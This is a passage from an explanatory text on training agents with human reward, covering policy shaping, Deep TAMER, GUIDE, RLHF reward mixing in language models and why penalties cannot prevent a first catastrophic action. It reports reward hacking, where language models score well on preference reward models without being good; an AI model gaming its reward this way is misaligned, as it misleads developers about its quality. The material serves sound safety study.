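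A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels still turns feedback into values. Δ is indeed a number, but the agent never adds it to a return, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points approval is worth. Having to decide that was the practical difficulty with the other methods.

A simulated teacher makes errors at random and does not tire, raise its standards or hint at future actions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues therefore had 26 people watch videos of Pac-Man and judge each move. The agent then learned for 1,000 games with C set to 0.7. Its average score on one board was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On another board the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

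The people did better because they accepted several strategies, while the simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong. The people also left about 30 percent of the moves unlabelled, which Advise can handle because a missing label leaves Δ unchanged. The experiment did not include reward shaping, so it doesn't show which method makes the best use of real people's feedback. The people also judged recordings, so their feedback could not change with the agent's progress, whereas the feedback from Sophie's players did.

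Later work has applied the same principle to larger problems. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network, so that a label in one state also affects the agent's choices in similar states. In simulation, their method on average matched or beat the methods they compared it with. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a version for agents that are already trained. A classifier predicts which actions would be ethical violations, and its predictions change the agent's choice of action without changing what the agent has learned. This reduced violations about as much as a method that trains agents to avoid them, but the agents performed somewhat worse at their tasks. Giving the classifier more weight reduced violations further.

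## How much faster agents learn with human reward in later work

Knox and Stone's tests of 2010 and 2012 used small tasks that an agent could learn alone within a few hundred episodes. Researchers have since given human reward to deep reinforcement learners, which use large neural networks and can learn directly from images. These agents usually need far more experience, so a person's help could save more of it. The measured saving depends on what the researchers count.

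### What counts as faster

To measure a speed-up, researchers first have to fix a level of performance, such as reaching the goal in 80 percent of attempts. The speed-up is then

(cost of reaching that level without human reward) / (cost of reaching it with human reward)

A comparison of how efficiently agents learn can count environment steps (the actions the agent takes), failures during learning, such as collisions, or trainer time, the minutes people spend practising, watching and responding. Total cost assigns a monetary value to all of these and adds the cost of computing and preparation.

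Trainer time is useful only for comparing methods that involve a person, because an agent that learns alone uses none. If the agent without human reward never reaches the chosen level of performance, researchers cannot calculate a speedup ratio, so they compare performance after a fixed amount of training.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how a method can win on one measure and lose on another. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained the arm to carry an object past obstacles. Their human reward came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The brain produces a characteristic response when a person sees a mistake, and a neural network estimated the probability p of that response. The agent learned from

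task reward + α(0.5 − p)

where α is the weight on the human signal. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps.

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

With a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate, well below that of the agent without human reward. Kim and colleagues think noise in the brain signals made the arm overcautious. The formula may also have rewarded delay, because at this weight a movement that looks harmless earns up to 0.25 whether or not it brings the object closer to its destination. Praise kept the corridor agent away from its goal in a similar way.

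The collision figures are weak evidence because their standard deviations run from 9 to 16, several times the means. The human signals were also recordings, taken from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot, and Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched a recorded response to a new action of the simulated arm. With nearly all twelve people's signals, agents learned faster at a weight of 0.3 than without human reward, but the researchers had chosen that weight because it did best.

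### Deep TAMER: bowling after 15 minutes

The original TAMER agents predicted approval from a few features that a designer had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced this model with a deep neural network, which learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. In Bowling, the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls. The agent acted about 20 times per second, and its input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers.

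A 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 signals, too few to train such a network from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of it in advance, on screens from random play, to compress the two images into 100 numbers. Only a small network that took these numbers as input had to learn to predict the trainer's approval. The agent also stored every signal and used it repeatedly, so it could update every 10 steps even though the trainer sent a signal only about every 25 steps.

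Nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling game. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. Two standard deep learners, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the game's score in the same 15 minutes. Five people also tried the original TAMER on the same screens, but it failed, probably because its weighted sum was too simple for raw images.

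The Deep TAMER agents trained for far fewer environment steps than the published deep learners, about 18,000 (15 minutes) compared with 50 to 100 million. The published learners scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 and never reached the Deep TAMER agents' level, so no speed-up ratio can be calculated. The 15 minutes exclude the trainer's 10 minutes of practice with each agent and the advance training of the network.

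Like TAMER, Deep TAMER ignores the task reward, so the experiment is not a test of adding human reward to task reward.

### GUIDE: fifty trainers

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *GUIDE*. Their agent adds the person's signal to the task reward at every step, as Sophie did, and learns from the sum with a deep network. The trainer sends the signal by hovering the mouse over a scale from −1 to 1. GUIDE assumes a constant reaction time, 2 seconds in one task and 1 second in the others, and credits each signal to what the agent was doing that much earlier. Meanwhile, a second network, like Knox and Stone's Ĥ, learns to predict the signals and supplies them when the person leaves.

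Fifty adults with no previous knowledge of the tasks or algorithms trained agents for up to 10 minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. The main baseline was DDPG, a standard deep learning algorithm, which received only task reward. GUIDE also uses DDPG, so the comparison isolates the effect of the human signal fairly well.

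| Task | Task reward | GUIDE compared with DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling, in a modified version | Number of pins hit, after each roll | Slightly better |
| Find Treasure, in a maze seen only in part | +10 for the treasure, −1 per step | Clearly better |
| Hide-and-Seek, chasing a moving opponent in a maze | +10 for the catch, −1 per step | Clearly better |

In the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than the baseline's, and it reached the baseline's level in about half the training time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to these tasks by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers.

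Human reward made almost no difference in Bowling. In this version, the agent makes one choice per roll, setting its starting position and when and where to steer, and learns immediately how many pins it hit. A trainer's signal therefore has little delay to make up for. In the Atari version, a score is hard to connect with one of many earlier key presses, which may explain much of Deep TAMER's advantage there.

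In Find Treasure, the trainers seem to have helped mainly by improving exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze faster than the baseline agents, but later in training the two groups explored at about the same rate.

GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99, although Knox and Stone recommend a low one for human reward. It also treats human feedback as an ordinary reward, while *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* calls the recognition that it is not one the central theoretical contribution of this line of research. The size of the rewards may explain why this did no visible harm in the mazes. Full approval is worth +1 and each step carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that loops through approved steps gets at most 0, whereas finding the treasure is worth 10. Without a step penalty, an agent could accumulate reward by looping.

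Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on a reward that experts had written for the maze tasks. Agents received it for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to the target. The researchers treat this reward as an upper limit for GUIDE. GUIDE agents came closest to that limit when their trainers were among the 15 people with the best scores on six short cognitive tests, such as rotating shapes mentally. The link between test scores and training results is hard to judge, because the published correlation coefficient is 7.522 and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

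### Making more of the same feedback

GUIDE's second network learns from the trainer's raw scores. *Pref-GUIDE*, from the same laboratory, trains it on comparisons instead, because the trainer's standards can change over time. It takes five seconds of feedback at a time and compares the ten short pieces of behaviour within them, which gives 45 pairs. The piece with the higher score in each pair counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, which counts as a tie.

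A reward model then learns a score r for each piece of behaviour, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the trainer prefers A 73 percent of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so it barely changes if the trainer becomes stricter over the session and lowers all scores about equally.

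Without recruiting new trainers, the researchers reused the saved agents and the recorded feedback from the 50 people in the GUIDE study, and continued training for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE's raw scores in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, apparently because some trainers' feedback was too poor to give useful comparisons.

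A second version let the 50 trainers' reward models vote on each pair, and trained a new model on the results. This did best in every task. In both mazes it even beat the experts' reward, so that reward was not an upper limit. But the votes use feedback from 50 people, so a designer who wanted a single maze agent would need 500 minutes of trainer time, compared with 10 for GUIDE. The voting version performs better after a given number of steps, but it needs far more trainer time unless many agents can share the votes.

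### Real and simulated trainers

GUIDE's trainers were people who reacted to the agent as it learned. *Pref-GUIDE* also used real people's reactions, but nobody watched its agents during the additional training to correct new mistakes. Many other experiments use a program as the trainer, as Griffith and colleagues did with Pac-Man and Frogger. A program is cheap to run and can repeat a session hundreds of times, but it usually derives its feedback from the task reward or a known solution.

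In a small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded pieces of behaviour. They often gave different ratings to pieces that had earned about the same task reward, whereas the simulated ratings did not vary in this way. Experiments with simulated ratings therefore leave out this variation, some of which is probably inconsistency and some of which may reflect things people care about that the task reward omits.

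Studies with real people tend to be small. For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 publications to find research on robots that learn from human feedback. Only 20 met their criteria, which required real participants and measurements of both the robot and the people. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the people the robots were meant for. Some of the 20 also trained the robot on simulated feedback before real people took part, which makes it harder to tell how much the people contributed.

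Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual reality experiment on how a robot should move around people. The feedback people volunteered was a better reflection of how safe they felt than the feedback the system asked for. This supports letting trainers give feedback whenever they want, as Sophie's players and GUIDE's trainers could, but the experiment measured the quality of the feedback, not how fast a robot learned from it.

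Few studies hold trainer time constant, but *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning compared recorded behaviours of a simulated hopping robot. Each spent 21 minutes with an interface that showed two behaviours at a time and 21 minutes with one that showed groups. The group interface led to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions. This is suggestive at most, since two equally good interfaces would give the group interface seven or more wins about 17 percent of the time. Robots can also learn quickly when a person takes over the controls, but then the person supplies actions as well as judgements.

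### Mixed rewards in language models

Developers of language models also combine human-derived reward with task reward, although no trainer watches the model learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, counts TAMER among the first approaches of this kind.

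A computer can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run a program on test cases. Developers call the result a verifiable reward, and it serves as the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the book, argues that human and verifiable rewards complement each other. Human preferences are noisy and inconsistent, but they cover tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. Automatic checks are more reliable, but on hard problems the model may rarely find an answer that earns a reward.

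With enough training on a preference model, the language model finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), this is why developers can train for much longer on verifiable rewards than on preference models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of that name, gives the combined reward for the last stage of training:

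Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is the sum of an accuracy check and a format check. The general reward is the reward model's score plus a format check. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language.

The formula describes a whole batch of prompts, in which mathematics, programming and logic prompts get the reasoning reward and other prompts get the general one. The reward model therefore doesn't normally add its score to the reward for a checked answer. Although the formula looks like Thomaz and Breazeal's sum, which applied approval and task reward to the same action in Sophie's kitchen, DeepSeek-R1 mostly applies them to different prompts and combines them only by using both to train the same network.

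The preferences also do not come directly from people. For helpfulness, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times in randomized order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps. Longer use risked reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming problems.

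The report gives benchmark scores from before and after this stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference for the model's answers) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (the same, on harder prompts) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |

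The largest gains are on the two preference benchmarks, as expected if the preference reward caused them. The table cannot confirm this, because the scores cover the whole stage and there is no matching run without preference rewards. DeepSeek had also used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the judgements that trained its helpfulness model, so ArenaHard probably favours the model trained with that reward.

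DeepSeek tested the language reward separately, on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. Adding it kept the mixing under control, hardly changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered programming scores. The company kept the reward because readers prefer text in one language. The theory of reward shaping gives reason to expect this small loss, since the language reward is not potential-based and can change which answers are best.

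Some developers apply the two kinds of reward one after the other. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that trained first on verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF to improve how it follows instructions and interacts with users. The data for such a stage can come more directly from people. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related model whose RLHF data included part of a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, along with synthetic safety examples. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) instead describes dividing the rewards by type of task, much like DeepSeek, with additional penalties to discourage reward hacking.

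Two experiments from 2026 tested mixtures more directly. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, adding code-based checks to scores from other models improved training, and the full combination did best. However, the scores were based on written criteria, not human preferences, and the benchmark, IF-Eval, consists of instructions that code can check, which favours a reward containing such checks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* combined a preference model with penalties that changed as new kinds of hacking appeared. This allowed longer training and better performance than the preference model alone.

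These experiments measured how good the models became, and none measured a speed-up from human reward in the sense used for GUIDE. For open-ended writing, the baseline is hard even to define, because the only reward to learn from is one derived from preferences.

The human part of the process also differs from live training. People, or models in their place, compare finished answers, so nobody has to work out which of several recent actions a late signal refers to. Generous praise also does less harm. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. But a live trainer who sees the agent exploiting a loophole can stop praising it at once, while a fixed reward model keeps scoring it highly until the developers intervene.

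## Why a reward cannot stop the action it judges

An agent that learns faster makes fewer mistakes overall, but with some mistakes even one is too many. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent would not accept it even once, including at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian. Human reward cannot rule out such an action, and the argument for this has five steps:

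1. The agent chooses each action from its current estimates of how good the available actions are.
2. Human reward changes the agent's behaviour only by changing those estimates.
3. The reward arrives after the action has begun.
4. It therefore cannot change that action, only later ones.
5. If a single occurrence is unacceptable, a change in later actions comes too late.

The estimates may be Q-values, a human-reward model's predictions, or a mixture of the two, as in action biasing. Saunders and colleagues reach the same conclusion for model-free agents, which learn without a model that predicts the effects of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

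### How many tries it takes to change a preference

Suppose an agent can choose between an unsafe action with a Q-value of 0.70 and a safe one with a Q-value of 0.50. It prefers the unsafe action, and a trainer punishes it each time it takes that action. Let y be the total that the Q-learning update moves the estimate towards: the task reward, plus the human reward, plus the discounted value of the next state. If y stays fixed, each update closes a fraction α of the gap between the Q-value and y. After n punished tries, the Q-value is

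Q = y + (1 − α)ⁿ (Q₀ − y)

where Q₀ is the starting value, here 0.70. Let y be −1. With the learning rate α at 0.3, one try lowers the Q-value to 0.19, and the agent now prefers the safe action. With α at 0.05, the Q-value falls to 0.615, then 0.534, then 0.458, so the change takes three tries. No learning rate reduces the number to zero. Even with α at 1, the agent has to take the action once before it has anything to learn from.

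Sometimes even repeated punishment cannot make the agent prefer the safe action. Suppose the unsafe action also earns a task reward of 1.6 and leads to a state with no further value. The trainer's −1 then brings y to 0.6, so the Q-value falls from 0.70 towards 0.60 and never drops below the safe action's 0.50. To change the preference, the trainer would have to send a signal below −1.1, but Sophie's players could not go below −1.

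The calculation also assumes that the trainer punishes every try equally. If the trainer reacts only to actual damage, and the action causes damage once in 1,000 tries, a penalty of −100 lowers its average value by only 0.1, from 0.70 to 0.60, so the agent still prefers the action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) illustrates the general problem with two policies. Leaving aside a small amount that both receive, one earns 311 on average but only 44 in the worst case, and the other always earns 310. An agent that maximizes its expected return chooses the first.

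A watching person can do better than a coded penalty for damage, because a person can punish a risky action even when it causes no damage. If an action causes damage once in 100 tries and the trainer punishes every try, an agent that needs three tries to change its preference has about a 3 percent chance of causing damage during those tries. That chance may be acceptable if the damage is a scratched table, but not if it is an injury to a child.

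### Exploration brings the action back

After its preference has changed, an agent that explores at random will still sometimes take the unsafe action. With two actions and a 10 percent rate of random exploration, half of the random choices are unsafe, so the agent takes the unsafe action on 5 percent of its visits to that state. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 visits is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

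or 99.4 percent. The chance passes 50 percent by the 14th visit. If the state offers ten actions and only one is unsafe, the chance over 100 visits is still 63 percent.

García and Fernández note that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is. As in the cliff-walking example, a harsher punishment does not affect the random choices of the ε-greedy rule. Under the softmax rule, it makes the punished action rarer but never rules it out.

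The designer can turn exploration off after training, but the agent has already tried the actions it needed to learn from, and its estimates may still be wrong. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalties give no guarantee even when the agent always takes the action it currently rates highest. Saunders and colleagues found that an agent can return to a punished action because its neural network partly forgets the penalty.

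### Harm the agent can make up for, and harm it cannot

Whether a few bad tries matter depends on whether the harm can be undone. After Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, the agent can use the lesson in its next attempt. If a car hits a pedestrian, driving well afterwards doesn't undo the injury. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. Some theorists assume that someone resets the agent from time to time, and others assume that the agent can always get back to where it was.

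Some theorists make a less obvious version of this assumption when they measure success. They compare the agent with an ideal policy only in the states that the agent reaches. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. By the theorists' measure, an agent that ends up in Hell is a success, because no action there is better than any other.

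Even a guarantee that the average loss per step will approach zero allows a great deal of harm. If a car has crashed 10 times after 100 trips and 100 times after 10,000, its crash rate has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, but its total number of crashes has grown tenfold. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore set the stricter goal of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run nearly as well as a human mentor would. The chance of doing so is the product of the chances at each step, so an agent with a 99.9 percent chance at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action might turn out wonderfully or disastrously.

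The five-step argument applies to any harm that is unacceptable even once, whether or not the damage is permanent. A burn may heal, but nobody would let a robot burn a child so that the robot could learn. The owner of a cup, however, may accept its loss as part of training a robot, even though the damage is permanent.

Some actions also interfere with the reward that should correct them. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a simulated arena in which the distance between two blocks determined the reward the agent received. A standard model-free agent learned to move the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the episode ended. Rewards for the actual task no longer registered, and a punishment sent through the same blocks presumably would not have either.

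### Cases that narrow the argument

When an agent approaches a hazard slowly, like the one walking towards a cliff, a trainer can sometimes prevent the accident by punishing the harmless steps that lead up to it. Each punished step still happens, but the punishment can change a later one.

The trainer has to do this before the accident becomes unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can prevent it by changing course just beforehand. Losing a point in the game Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time, and they call such a state irrecoverable.

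As a rough example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the trainer takes 0.6 seconds to respond, the car covers another 12 metres before braking. The trainer must therefore notice the danger while the car is at least 52 metres from it, or further if the agent needs several signals before it brakes.

Chance can make the point of no return come even earlier. In an example by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone flies between buildings in wind. From one position, the wind could blow it into a building whether it flies north or east. The trainer would have to punish the move into that position, although nothing bad has happened yet and the drone may well get through.

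TAMER's fast updates shorten the delay but do not remove it. A signal can affect the agent's next choice, but the trainer needs time to react. In mountain car, the agent completes the action that the trainer is judging and one to three more before the signal can take effect.

Faster computing cannot remove the trainer's reaction time. Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER, which plans from predicted human reward, recalculated the value of every state in a small grid about 40 times during each 800-millisecond step. Its behaviour could still lag up to a few steps behind a change in the predicted reward.

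Generalization from similar states can prevent even the first occurrence of a catastrophic action, which makes it the strongest of the cases that limit the argument. If a trainer has punished a robot for moving too fast near a chair, the robot may slow down near a person without ever having hit one. This requires a similar action that is harmless enough to try and punish, and a model that treats the two actions as alike.

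Both requirements can go unmet. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous, so there is no slightly bad version of letting go. The robot might practise with plastic cups, but its trainer would have to hope that it applies the lesson to porcelain ones. It could also generalize too far and refuse to put a cup down on a table.

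Plaut, Zhu and Russell make the idea of similarity precise. Suppose a mentor shows the agent what to do in situation x′, and the agent does the same in situation x. They assume that this reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with what the mentor would have done in x. The number L says how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations differ. If L is 0.1, advice from a situation at distance 0.2 costs at most 2 percentage points of safety, while at distance 5 the bound is 50 points and the advice may be of little use. But the assumption is not enough by itself. The three prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or face near-certain catastrophe. They can guarantee safety with fewer and fewer questions only when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were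 harmless.

A very large penalty can reduce the number of tries, but not below one. In the earlier calculation with α at 0.05, any y below −3.3 changes the agent's preference after the first try instead of the third. A large penalty can also outweigh a tempting task reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large the penalty needs to be in tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. The reward for reaching an unsafe state has to be below

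(R_min − R_max) × D / C

or below R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest time, on average, that a policy which always finishes can take to reach an end state. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, and it is 1 when actions have certain results.

In one of their examples, each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the unsafe state carries no extra penalty, the best policy goes straight to it, because the total reward is −1 instead of −2. With R_min at −1, R_max at 0, D at 2 and C at 1, the formula gives −2, so any reward below −2 for the unsafe state makes the goal the better choice.

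This result describes the policy the agent eventually learns, not what it does while learning. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm, the agent chooses an action, observes the new state, and receives the penalty only if that state is unsafe. The agent estimates the size of the penalty from its own experience. When results are uncertain, it may have to enter unsafe states repeatedly before the estimate is large enough.

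Large penalties can also disrupt learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that such penalties slowed it. Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard agent that earned +1 for each apple it ate and −1 for falling off a cliff. When they tried penalties of −5 and −10, training did not converge. Some deep learning systems also clip every reward to a range such as −1 to +1 to keep training stable, which prevents any penalty from being much larger than the other rewards.

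### Cases that defeat the argument

A planner with a good enough model can reject an action before trying it, because it can predict where the action would lead and apply the penalty to the predicted state. Saunders and colleagues compare this to how chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

Thomas and colleagues work out the penalty that such a planner needs. In its calculations, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. If an irrecoverable state always leads to an unsafe one within H steps, the planner will rank every safe action above every unsafe one as long as

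C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest task rewards per step. If these are 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 1.73 when H is 100. A more distant accident requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before it happens, and because discounting reduces the penalty more.

The guarantee holds only if an engineer specifies which states are unsafe and the accident follows soon enough for the planner to foresee it. The model must also predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and at least one action must look good enough under the most pessimistic of these predictions. In unfamiliar surroundings, the set may have to be so wide that no action passes this test.

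The working version of the algorithm departs from these conditions. It first collects data with random actions, and it averages several models' predictions because planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. In simulated walking and running tasks, it had far fewer safety violations than several model-free methods, but it still had some. People are also particularly hard to model. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate humans accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

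Planning helps only if the agent's reward model already rates the predicted state as bad. VI-TAMER plans with a model of human reward learned from a trainer's reactions to real behaviour, so the model may not rate a hazard as bad if nobody has reacted to it yet. Knox and Stone tested such agents away from the route they had learned. Of 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten off-route squares tested, some of which they may never have visited. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, only 9 of the 19 found another way to the goal. These tests measured whether agents reached the goal, not whether they avoided harm, but the second result shows that planning with learned human reward can fail when the environment changes.

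People can fill this gap by judging imagined behaviour. In a method called ReQueST, which Rahtz and colleagues tested in a simulated 3D arena, the human reward arrives before the agent has acted at all. The arena had three apples to eat and a cliff around the edge. The method has four stages:

1. People explore the arena while trying to stay safe, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action.
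2. The network produces short videos of imagined behaviour. A person watches them and draws a curve of the reward that each moment deserves, with negative values near the edge.
3. A second network learns to predict these rewards. It then helps to generate new videos that it rates especially high or low, so that the person can correct its mistakes.
4. The agent enters the real arena. It imagines 128 random sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first half of it and plans again.

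The standard model-free agent fell off the cliff more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes by the people who explored it. Leaving the recordings of those mistakes out of the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

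This is an exception to the five-step argument, because human reward changed the agent's estimates before its first real action. It also took a lot of human time. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring, and one person spent another 10 hours drawing rewards. The method needs people who can explore the environment safely, which may take an expert if the task is flying a helicopter, and who can recognize danger in an imagined video. The agent still made a few errors in the real arena, so the method makes a first catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

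An earlier paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), reports a similar result in simpler two-dimensional tasks. The reward model detected every unsafe state in a set of test recordings, although the agent had visited none during training. Rahtz and colleagues note, however, that the network that predicted the environment had learned from random exploration, which could itself have been unsafe.

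A reward sent before an action can also stop that action, but only if the agent is built to use it that way. Sophie's algorithm credited such rewards to the previous action. The agent would instead have to announce its intended action, wait, and apply the trainer's signal to that action before making a final choice. Similarly, the version of TAMER tested on the robot Nexi learns from feedback on intended actions.

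Even then, the warning has to outweigh the agent's existing preference. Suppose the agent from the earlier calculation announces the unsafe action, and the trainer's warning sets y to −1. With α at 0.3, the Q-value drops to 0.19 and the agent switches to the safe action. With α at 0.05, it drops only to 0.615, so the agent still takes the unsafe action unless it waits for two more warnings. A command that cancels the action would stop the agent regardless of the Q-value.

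### When the agent has stopped learning

These calculations assume that the agent is still learning. Developers often fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before releasing it. In the formula for repeated punishment, fixing the weights is the same as setting α to 0, so the Q-value stays at Q₀ however many penalties follow.

A language model with fixed weights can still respond to a complaint, because it reads the complaint before writing its next reply. The complaint works as an instruction rather than a reward, and it doesn't affect the model's conversations with other people. Clicking a button to give a bad rating doesn't change the model's weights. The developers may use the rating to train a later version, but until they release it, the current one remains as likely as before to make the same mistake in the same situation.

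## Penalties tested against blocking in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues compared penalties with blocking on agents learning to play three Atari games. It doesn't normally matter how often a game-playing agent dies, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic.

| Game | Learning algorithm | Catastrophe | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | 46 more than the best return |
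| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | 1 |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on the first level | 15,000 more than the best return |

For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of the game at reduced speed. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person sent the game a safe one instead and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In Pong it replaced every blocked action with "up", while in Road Runner it made the agent choose again, which is a form of action pruning.

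Other agents received the penalties without the blocking, after a person had trained them while blocking all their catastrophes. The experiment therefore tested whether penalties alone could keep agents safe once the protection ended, and not just whether an agent needs a first bad experience to learn from.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return that agents achieved without any oversight. An agent with accurate estimates would therefore never cause a catastrophe to score more points later. A penalty that large was impossible in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm used there clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so two successful shots at invaders could more than make up for shooting a barrier.

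Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong total is less serious than it looks, because the ordinary game gives agents no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. Penalties alone greatly reduced the totals, but agents kept causing catastrophes in all three games, at a rate that did not appear to be falling to zero. Blocking prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and made them much rarer in Road Runner.

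Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though the agent's chosen action often had no effect. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster than the agents with penalties alone and scored much better overall.

### Why the agents went back to punished actions

When an agent stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state, updating the others doesn't change the value stored for a punished action. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update that improves its play in one situation can change its output in another. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, whether or not it leads to an accident.

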